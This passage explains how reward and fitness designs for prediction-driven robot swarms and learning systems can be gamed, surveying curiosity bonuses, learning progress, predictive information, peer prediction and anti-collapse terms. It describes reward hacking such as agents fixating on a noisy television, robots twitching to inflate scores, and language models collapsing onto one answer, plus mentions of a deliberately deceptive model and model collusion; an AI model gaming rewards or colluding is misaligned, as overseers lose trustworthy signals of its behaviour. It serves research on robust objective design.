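In all the redesigns so far, robots still score best when the scored readings are easy to predict. A designer can add a second reward for readings that change. If this reward is weak or easy to satisfy, the robots still settle into predictable behavior. If it is too strong, they score best by finding the least predictable thing in the arena and staying beside it.

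### Credit for each sensor state

Hamann tried such an addition a year after the first ring experiment. The reasoning, as *Evolving Diverse Collective Behaviors Independent of Swarm Density* (2015) puts it, is that prediction needs "a complementary force that represents curiosity and exploration". Hamann, Schmickl and Zahadat (2015) describe the resulting method, diverse-prediction, in *Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States*. A sensor state is one combination of readings, so an agent with four binary sensors has 16 possible states. The fitness function is

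F = Σ c(z) / v(z)

The sum runs over every state z that the swarm visited, where v(z) is the number of visits to that state and c(z) is the number of correct predictions for it. Each state adds its success rate to the sum, however rarely it occurs. A swarm whose readings never change visits only one state, so it can earn credit only for that state.

The researchers again simulated 20 agents on a ring. They evolved 50 genomes for 75 generations, with 200 runs per setting, on rings of length 5, 20 and 50. They mapped each evolved behaviour by how far the agents travelled and how large their biggest cluster was, then measured how evenly the behaviours filled the map. Diverse-prediction filled it more evenly than prediction alone or networks with random weights, although all three were far from even. The test did not measure whether any of the behaviours was useful.

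The hypothetical robot described earlier, which has one wall sensor, illustrates what the formula rewards. Its predictor repeats the latest reading as its prediction, and a run lasts 100 steps.

| Behaviour | Success rate, open floor | Success rate, wall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still on open floor | 100/100 | not visited | 1.00 |
| Wanders, meets ten walls | 60/70 | 20/30 | 1.52 |
| Meets one wall, then stands still on open floor | 96/97 | 2/3 | 1.66 |

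Wandering now scores higher than standing still, but briefly visiting a wall once and then standing still scores even higher. The formula gives credit for having seen a state, and further visits add nothing unless they improve the success rate. It therefore penalises a robot that never senses anything new, but not one that stops exploring early.

The formula can also reward noise. If four sensors switched on and off at random, all 16 states would occur. A predictor would get half of the readings right in each state. If the formula gave partial credit for these, F would be 8, while a perfectly predicted constant view would score only 1.

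Kaiser points out another limit, which is that continuous sensors have infinitely many states. A designer would have to group similar readings, and the choice of groups would determine what counted as variety.

### A battery, a lamp and a penalty for monotony

In *Evolving Dynamic Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser, Kluth and Hamann (2023) write that all the behaviours their method had generated were "static or repetitive". They wanted robots to change their behaviour when their sensor readings changed. Kaiser's thesis describes experiments of this kind in detail.

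Five simulated robots started in a mostly empty "safe zone". The adjacent "risk zone" had 34 obstacles and a lamp that recharged the robots' batteries. A full battery lasted 2,000 time steps and a run lasted 3,000, so a robot that never visited the lamp stopped before the end and earned no further fitness. Each robot had five distance sensors, a light sensor, a compass and a battery gauge. The predictor forecast only the distance and light readings, because the compass and battery readings were trivial to predict.

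Kaiser tested two additions to the prediction reward. With the homing reward, a robot's score at each step was

b × A + (1 − b) × L

where b is the battery level, A the prediction accuracy and L the light reading, all between 0 and 1. As the battery runs down, the score depends less on prediction and more on being near the lamp.

With the curiosity reward, the score was the smaller of A and 1 − p. The penalty p stayed at 0 until a robot's readings had been constant for 150 steps, then rose by 0.005 per step. It returned to 0 as soon as any reading changed.

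Kaiser combined the curiosity reward with changes to the robots and their surroundings. In some runs, robots shared their battery charge equally when they touched. In others, the obstacles and the lamp moved four times during the run, or batteries in the risk zone could suddenly go flat. The thesis gives the chance of a battery going flat as 0.0013 per step and as 40 per cent for a robot that spends the whole run in the zone. A chance of 0.0013 per step would add up to 98 per cent over the whole run, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

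Each of the six settings had ten runs of evolution. All ten runs with the homing reward produced robots that drove to the lamp and stayed around it, spending a median of 2,754 steps in the risk zone. They had no reason to leave, because the formula gives a higher score at the lamp. If forecasts are 90 per cent accurate everywhere, a fully charged robot at the lamp scores 0.9 per step, while a robot in the far corner with half its charge and a light reading of 0.1 scores 0.5.

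Most runs with the curiosity reward ended at the lamp too. In several others, the robots followed the walls or wandered at random, passing the lamp often enough to stay charged. In five runs, the robots failed to recharge, mostly because they drove in circles in the safe zone until their batteries ran out. Four of those five were in the setting where sudden discharge was the only change.

A few runs produced robots that responded to their battery level by changing where they circled or wandered. Kaiser's two examples come from runs with energy sharing, and one of those runs also had the risk of sudden discharge. The predictor adjusted its light forecasts as the robots moved between the zones in the circling example, but not in the wandering one. Constant forecasts were enough for the distance sensors in both.

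The curiosity reward was easy to satisfy. Light intensity varied gradually across the arena, so a circling robot's light reading changed constantly and the penalty never applied. Even for a motionless robot whose forecasts were 80 per cent accurate, the penalty would not lower the score until p passed 0.2, after 190 steps, and one small movement would then reset the penalty.

Kaiser did not run the plain prediction reward in this arena, expecting it to produce only repetitive behaviour again. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the curiosity reward from that of the battery, which gave robots a reason to move regardless of the rest of the formula. Too few runs produced responsive robots to show which change mattered, and Kaiser found no significant bias towards responsive behaviour in any setting.

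### Rewarding prediction error

Kaiser's curiosity reward only penalises monotony, so it gives robots no reason to seek out unpredictable readings. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a curiosity reward usually increases as the agent's predictions get worse. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, reward the agent with the surprise of each observation, −log p, which is the quantity organisms minimise in Friston's theory.

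Such an agent has no incentive to stay in a dark room, because it earns nothing for a view it can already predict. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 simulated environments without rewarding them for the task. One version of the agent still scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks creates less familiar patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall.

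Randomness causes the opposite failure. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each result a probability of one half, so the agent earns a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, for every toss, however long it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents also earned a reward for finding the exit room, but they learned to reach it far more slowly than without the television, though some eventually reached it reliably.

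*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television a "reward-hacking policy", another term for specification gaming. Agents can also create the noise themselves. In the colour task, robots rewarded for prediction error could choose their opinions at random, which would make their messages hard for one another to predict.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured how much damage this can do. An agent moved around a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell showed a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half kept the same picture, while each cell in the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. Over 35,000 steps, the agent trained a model to predict the pictures. The researchers then measured the model's error on the fixed half.

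An agent that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35, averaged over five runs. An agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the fixed half within a few thousand steps and ended at 7.11. A model that outputs 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07, so this agent's model had learned essentially nothing about the learnable pictures.

### Rewarding learning progress

The usual repair is to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to the early 1990s, when the problem first appeared. In its simplest form,

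reward = error before learning from an observation − error afterwards

Constant sensor readings soon bring no reward, because the model has no error left to remove. Random noise brings no reward on average, because learning from one picture does not help the model predict the next. Only readings that the model is still learning to predict continue to bring reward.

The idea is harder to apply than it looks from the formula. Bhaskara and Wang tested it on the same grid, along with their own version. In their version, a second network learns to estimate how much error will remain at each cell after training, and the agent's reward is its current error minus this estimate.

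| Reward | Final error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| None, random movement | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Error above the learned estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The one-step version avoided the total failure but still did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from a single observation, which is noisy. Random movement was also hard to beat because the grid had no walls to keep a wandering agent out of the fixed half.

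*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) addresses the same weakness by comparing the model's current error with a second network's estimate of the previous version's error. It tests this in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, and counts how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the car reaches. In the noisy version, the car has an extra action that replaces its observation with random numbers.

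| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The features in the last row are meant to capture only what the agent can affect. That filters out a television playing in the background, but not one the agent controls with a remote. Learning progress held up best under noise, but without noise, four of the six other methods tested covered more than it did. Hou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a maze, where their method explored most with noise and another method explored most without it.

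Minimize surprise cannot use this repair as it stands, because its predictor's weights stay fixed throughout a trial, so there is no learning progress to measure. The designer would need a predictor that trains while the robot is running, like the one in Kaiser's machine-learning trial.

### How the weight moves the optimum

With a fixed predictor, a designer could instead add accuracy and variety together and choose a weight w between 0 and 1:

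S = (1 − w) A + w V

The following example is an illustration. Let V be the entropy of the sensor's readings in bits. For a binary sensor that reads 1 in a share q of the steps,

V = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is 0 for a constant reading and 1 for an even mixture. The robot with the wall sensor can now stand still on open floor, wander with the predictor that counts three steps per wall, or park beside a flickering object that sets its sensor to 0 or 1 at random.

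| Behaviour | A | V | S at w = 0.05 | S at w = 0.5 | S at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1.00 | 0 | **0.95** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Wanders | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | **0.89** | 0.88 |
| Parks beside the flicker | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 | **0.95** |

Standing still is best when the weight w is below 0.10, wandering is best between 0.10 and 0.77, and parking beside the flicker is best above 0.77. The range for wandering depends on the predictor. With a predictor that always outputs 0, wandering is only 70 per cent predictable and is best only between 0.25 and 0.63. If the robot could not wander, the best behaviour would switch from standing still to parking beside the flicker at w = 1/3.

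Evolution would also start with poor predictors. The first forecasts are all near 0.5, so A is about 0.5 for all three behaviours and they differ only in variety. The flicker then scores highest at any weight above zero. Even a weight that makes wandering the best final behaviour could therefore lead the first generations to the flicker, and evolution would later have to replace it with wandering.

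Even with a well-chosen weight, the reward favors variety for its own sake. A robot that rocked back and forth at a wall so that its sensor read 0, 1, 0, 1 would have an A of 1 and a V of 1, so it would get the maximum score at every weight without exploring anything.

### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

The best weight depends on the surroundings, which the designer may not know in advance. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose between the two extremes before each episode, rewarding either familiar states, as SMiRL does, or unfamiliar ones. Earlier methods switched between the two aims at fixed intervals.

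The program makes this choice with a bandit algorithm, which tries each option repeatedly and increasingly picks the one with the better results. It judges an episode by how far the entropy H of the agent's states differs from that of an agent acting at random:

feedback = |H − H_random| / H_random

A random agent does not react to what it observes, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the agent being evaluated is controlling its surroundings. The formula contains no information about the task.

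| Environment | Always avoiding surprise | Always seeking surprise | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Stands still | Reaches the goal | Seeks surprise and reaches the goal |
| Tetris | Survives | Loses | Avoids surprise and survives |
| Butterflies, large map | Catches them | Keeps away from them | Avoids surprise and catches more than half |
| Butterflies, small map | Catches most of them | Keeps away from them | Seeks surprise and keeps away from them |

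In the butterfly game, the agent's task is to catch butterflies that fly about at random. Catching them makes the map less varied. On the small map, catching and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the feedback did not favour catching, and the adaptive agent settled on avoiding them. It also avoided them when Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with butterflies. Even a random agent caught many there, so avoiding them changed the entropy more than catching them did.

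They also tried five simplified Atari games that they had not selected for entropy. In Freeway, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's points. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, a trained player and a random one experienced similar entropy, so controlling entropy was largely unrelated to playing well.

No known study has tried this method on the colour task, but a rough calculation suggests that it would favour avoiding surprise. Suppose each robot receives four opinions. If all the robots choose colours at random, the share of white opinions has an entropy of 2.03 bits. The floor reading adds 0.93 bits at a difficulty of 0.52, which opinions cannot change. A fixed opinion would remove the whole 2.03 bits, lowering the total by 69 per cent. Seeking surprise could raise the entropy of the opinions to 2.32 bits at most, increasing the total by 10 per cent.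 Avoiding surprise therefore has the larger effect, and the swarm could again score best by settling on one colour.

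## Scores on which a constant output earns nothing

A bonus for variety leaves the credit for constant readings in place, so the designer has to balance the two rewards. The designer can instead subtract from the score whatever a constant output would have earned.

When the invented robot with one wall sensor wanders, a predictor that repeats the latest reading is right 80 per cent of the time and one that always outputs 0 is right 70 per cent of the time, a lead of 0.10 for the first. If the robot stands still on open floor, both predictors are always right and the lead is 0. R², the score in Kaiser's machine-learning trial, makes a similar comparison with a constant forecast.

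### Predictive information

Predictive information does the same subtraction in bits. In its simplest form, it is

predictive information = H(next reading) − H(next reading, given the present one)

The first term is the entropy of the readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the next reading once the present one is known. Three binary sensors illustrate the difference from accuracy:

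| Sensor | Best possible accuracy | H(next) | H(next, given present) | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Predictive information gives no reward to a constant sensor, which would get full marks for accuracy alone, or to a coin flip, which would get full marks for entropy alone. According to *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013), a robot that maximises predictive information should show "a high variety of behavior without becoming chaotic or purely random". *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) points out that the designer need not say what the sensors mean, an advantage this score shares with other rewards for prediction.

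Ay and colleagues applied the measure to a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with several obstacles. Predictive information was highest when the robot both explored and responded to its surroundings, so a parked robot would not have scored highest. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) then used it to train chains of physically connected robots, each with its own controller and no way to communicate with the others. Maximising predictive information separately for each wheel led to more coordinated movement, presumably because a wheel that works against its neighbours cannot move both freely and predictably.

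Neither experiment gave the robots a task. According to *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011), a review that discusses the work of Ay and colleagues, such measures should rise as a robot learns to behave appropriately, but it is "not at all clear" that a robot that maximises them will behave appropriately.

One reason to doubt this score is that a robot can also defeat it by twitching back and forth at a wall. This produces the alternating sensor readings in the table, which earn 1 bit, the most a binary sensor allows. The wandering robot earns only 0.19 bits. If the score uses the last three readings instead of one, the wandering robot's departures from walls become predictable and it earns about 0.47 bits, still less than half of what twitching earns.

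Finer sensors make the best loop longer, but a robot can still score well by looping. A robot that circles past eight distinguishable light levels, one per step, earns log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Kaiser's box-pushing robots circled under a lamp and had roughly this kind of light reading, so the score might have rewarded the circling they already did.

### Paying people to agree

Rewarding predictive information within a single trial would not help in the colour task either, because the swarm's opinions stop changing once it agrees, so a correct consensus scores as low as a wrong one. A useful score has to compare the swarm's answers on different floors.

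Economists have studied a similar problem with human judges. A company may want people to label thousands of images as acceptable or offensive without checking the labels itself. It can score each person's labels against other people's, which economists call peer prediction. The simplest version pays two people when they agree on an image.

If everyone labels every image "acceptable", they always agree and avoid the work of looking at the images. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls a strategy like this uninformative because its reports do not depend on what the person observed. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that in some earlier schemes constant reports form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change, and that one such equilibrium earns more than honest reporting. In another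 scheme, constant reports earn the highest possible reward.

Their repair is to pay only for agreement beyond what the two people's habits would produce:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

The first term is 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is how often the two people's answers would match by chance, calculated from other questions that each person answered, with no question in common. The score is 1 − 1 = 0 if both always say "white", and it averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if both toss coins.

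Suppose that two observers are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and that white is the right answer to half of the questions. They agree on the same question when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), a total of 0.68. Their answers to different questions match half of the time, so their score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

The score measures information, not accuracy. If white is the right answer to 90 per cent of the questions, the same two observers' answers to different questions match 61.5 per cent of the time, and they score only 0.065. Someone who always says "white" is right more often than either observer but still scores 0.

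Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium earns a higher reward. People earn the same reward in one other equilibrium, where everyone looks carefully and then reports the opposite of what they see. They found that honest reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each question has even a slight chance of reaching a trusted person who reports honestly and is right more than half of the time. Their scheme assumes that people do not know whom they will be compared with, so the pairs cannot collude.

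### Language models as the reporters

Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that a language model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote often ends up giving the same answer to every problem. This reward has the same weakness as the simplest payment scheme, and researchers have recently tried several forms of peer prediction on language models instead.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's repair to choose which web pages a model should summarise. For each page, the program drafts a summary of other pages, splits it into claims and checks whether the page supports or contradicts each one. The page's score is its agreement with other pages on the same claim, minus its agreement with them across different claims. The program leaves out pages that score below 0.06.

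They tested the method on questions with four reliable pages, one thin but correct page and two misleading pages, and checked the answers in the summaries against known correct answers.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise all the pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keep only claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Leave out low-scoring pages | 72.3% | 77.1% |

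In a further test, Jiang and colleagues added four pages that contradicted every claim. A score based on majority agreement rewarded these pages, and also ranked a page containing hidden instructions above the truthful ones. The corrected score gave the four pages nearly zero and kept the truthful ones at the top. This test resembles the failure in the colour task, because all four pages gave the same answer to every claim. However, Jiang and colleagues did not train anything on the score, so the test shows that the score can detect a fixed answer but doesn't show that it prevents a learner from finding another way to score well.

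Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, did train models on such a reward. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give up an answer because the user disagrees. A model answered each true-or-false question 64 times, and each response also predicted how many people would answer "true". Their reward, the Bayesian Truth Serum, pays an answer for being more common than the group predicted:

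information score = ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share)

A second term rewards accurate predictions. If all 64 responses are "true" and each comes with a prediction that every response will be "true", the information score is ln(1/1), or 0, and the prediction term is also 0, so unanimity earns nothing.

However, Mytsyk and colleagues note that "unrewarded is not the same as repelled". Training of this kind changes the model according to differences between the rewards within a group. A unanimous group has no such differences, so a model that always gives one answer keeps giving it. The scores can also reward movement towards a single answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of the responses are "true" when the group predicted 70 per cent. Each "true" receives ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, while each "false" receives ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. Training then makes "true" still more common until the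 predictions match its actual frequency.

Two of their runs did collapse onto one answer. One left out the prediction term, but the other used the full reward, on Phi-3. On their main model, SmolLM3-3B, the full reward lowered the share of answers that changed under pressure from 23 to 4 per cent and raised accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 per cent. On the same test, three of the other four models changed little. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

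Like the swarm's consensus time, the main measurement used by Mytsyk and colleagues could not detect a constant output. A model that always answers "true" never changes its answer under pressure, so it appears not to be sycophantic at all. They recognised the collapsed models by accuracy, which fell to about 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements.

A different version needs no forecasts from the models that answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a separate model, the expert, predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's:

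score = ln Pr(answer B, given answer A) − ln Pr(answer B)

This score applies the same subtraction as predictive information, but to two answers instead of two moments. An 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive regained most of its lost accuracy after training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters.

A constant answer scores zero here only if the expert already predicts it. If every model began to answer "1" and the expert had no information about the change, seeing one "1" could raise the probability it assigns to another, and the constant answer would earn a positive score. Qiu and colleagues did not test this case in their training runs and leave collusion between models largely to further research.

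### Two swarms on the same floor

As far as is known, nobody has tried peer prediction on the colour task. The calculations below illustrate how it might work if its score replaced the prediction reward entirely.

The designer tests a genome on several floors and on copies of them with the colours swapped, so half the floors are mostly white and half are mostly black, and nobody has to count tiles. The score is the agreement between the opinions of two robots from the same swarm at the end of each trial, minus the agreement between robots on different floors. A swarm that always chooses white scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always decides correctly scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

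But robots in the same swarm exchange opinions, which breaks the assumption that reporters cannot collude. If they copied one another until they all agreed on a random colour, they would choose white in some trials and black in others, and would also score 0.5 without learning anything about the floor.

The solution is to compare robots that have never met. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) proposes a score for a single worker, such as a computer program, that can repeat a task independently. The worker does one task twice. If the two answers differ, the score is −1. If they match, the worker answers new tasks until it repeats that answer, and the score is the number of new tasks minus 1. A worker that always gives the same answer repeats it on the first new task and scores 0. A worker that always correctly identifies which of two equally common colours it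 sees needs two new tasks on average, so its average score is 1.

For the robots, this suggests running the same genome twice on each floor from different starting positions, and comparing opinions between the two runs. If each run ends in the correct consensus with probability q, the score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 0.5

The table applies both comparisons at a problem difficulty of 0.52, assuming that the majority rule always leads to a consensus.

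| Update rule | Robots in the same run | Robots in separate runs on the same floor |
|---|---|---|
| Always white | 0 | 0 |
| Colour of the tile under the robot | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Consensus reached by chance | 0.50 | 0 |
| Majority rule (83.5% correct) | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Always the commoner colour | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always the rarer colour | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second comparison lets evolution improve controllers in steps. A controller that answers with the colour of one tile already scores higher than one with a fixed opinion, and more reliable rules score higher still. Most of the random controllers in the first generation would probably score 0, so the few that responded to the floor would make up most of the parents.

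Chance would make these differences harder to detect. On six floors, a swarm that agreed on a colour at random would choose the same colour in both runs on every floor in one of 64 evaluations, on average. With 50 genomes in each generation, some might survive by luck, so the designer would need more floors or repeated tests. Chance can also make a score negative, and fitness-proportional selection cannot use negative scores. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to avoid negative payments, but then the rule that uses one tile would score 1.05, only 5 per cent more than the 1.00 for a fixed opinion.

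The score also cannot specify which question the swarms should answer. Swarms that always chose the rarer colour would score as well as correct ones, as would swarms that answered reliably about something else, such as the colour of most tiles near the walls.

### Networks that predict their own representations

A fixed output can also defeat the training of image-recognition networks, many of which first learn from unlabeled images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs can later use to classify the image. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), training adjusts the encoder so that the embedding of one view of an image, such as a cropped part, predicts the embedding of another view.

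The encoder therefore helps produce both the forecast and its target. If it gives every image the same embedding, every forecast is right. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, the embeddings vary in only a few of the available directions. Balestriero and LeCun point out that training a network to reconstruct the image itself resists collapse, because the embedding has to contain enough information to recover the original. The floor sensor played a similar role in the colour task.

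*VICReg* (2021) prevents complete collapse with a variance term. For each number in the embedding, the training program measures the standard deviation S across a batch of different images and adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 − S)

An encoder with a constant output has an S of about 0, so its penalty is about 1 for each number in the embedding. The penalty shrinks as the embeddings spread out and disappears when S reaches 1. A second term keeps the embeddings of two views of the same image close together, and a third penalizes numbers that duplicate one another, which helps prevent dimensional collapse.

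Measuring spread by the standard deviation, S, protects better against collapse than using the variance, S², because the slope of the variance, 2S, approaches zero as the embeddings shrink. A penalty on the variance is therefore weakest when the encoder is closest to collapse. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) tested both penalties with weights spanning five orders of magnitude. The encoder collapsed under both if the weight was low enough, but with the variance penalty it collapsed at weights 35 to 130 times higher.

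LeJEPA replaces the minimum spread with a stricter requirement, pushing the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. It checks this by projecting them onto many random lines. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, under their assumptions, this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks. A simple classifier using embeddings from one of their encoders reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard image test.

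*When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) tried LeJEPA on measurements recorded over time and removed the term to see what would happen:

| Encoder | Spread of the embeddings | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | not given | 54.11% |
| LeJEPA without the term | 0.000 | 31.26% |
| LeJEPA with the term, four weights | 0.964 to 0.983 | 59.84% to 61.00% |

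Without the term, training made the encoder much worse than leaving it untrained. With the term, classification improved, but on all five forecasting datasets the trained encoders had larger errors than the untrained one, whichever weight the researchers used. The embeddings varied, but the variation did not help with forecasting.

Where the designer applies the term also matters. LeJEPA applies it to the output of some extra layers, while later tasks use an earlier layer. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that this earlier layer's output was far from the intended distribution, and argues for applying such terms to the representation that later tasks use.

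The colour task would require the same care. A variance term on the predictor's floor forecasts might not prevent a fixed opinion, because the forecasts can vary with the floor while the opinion does not. The designer would have to apply the term to the opinion, for example by subtracting

w × max(0, 1 − 2D)

from the prediction score, where D is the standard deviation, across trials, of the share of robots that end up choosing white. A fixed opinion has a D of 0 and loses w. A swarm that decides correctly on evenly split floors has a D of 0.5 and loses nothing. With the scores of 0.81 and 0.77 from the earlier experiments, any w above 0.04 would put the correct swarm ahead. This calculation is also untested, and a swarm that reached consensus by chance would escape most of the penalty.

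### What each score needs and what it misses

None of these scores requires the correct answer to every question, but each needs something that prediction-only fitness does not.

| Score | What it needs | What can score well without being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive information | Enough readings to estimate the entropies | Twitching and other regular loops |
| Agreement beyond chance | Several questions and reporters who cannot collude | Reversed answers |
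| Bayesian Truth Serum | A large group that also predicts its own answers | Reversed answers |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Independent runs on the same question | Reliable answers to a different question |
| Variance term | A varied set of inputs and a suitable weight | Variation that does not help with the task |

Hamann's diverse-prediction differs from all of them in that a constant view still earns credit for one sensor state.

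A robot can calculate its own predictive information, but the scores for opinions need a program that collects the swarm's answers from several trials, so robots working on a single floor could not use those scores to keep evolving.

These scores also fail to reward behaviour that is useful because it stays the same, such as robots holding their positions as observation posts or always choosing the same colour as a shared signal.

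In the colour task, testing the finished swarm on one floor whose more common colour is known would reveal whether its answers are reversed. Detecting answers that depend on something else would take more such floors, because those answers could match the more common colour on any single floor by chance.
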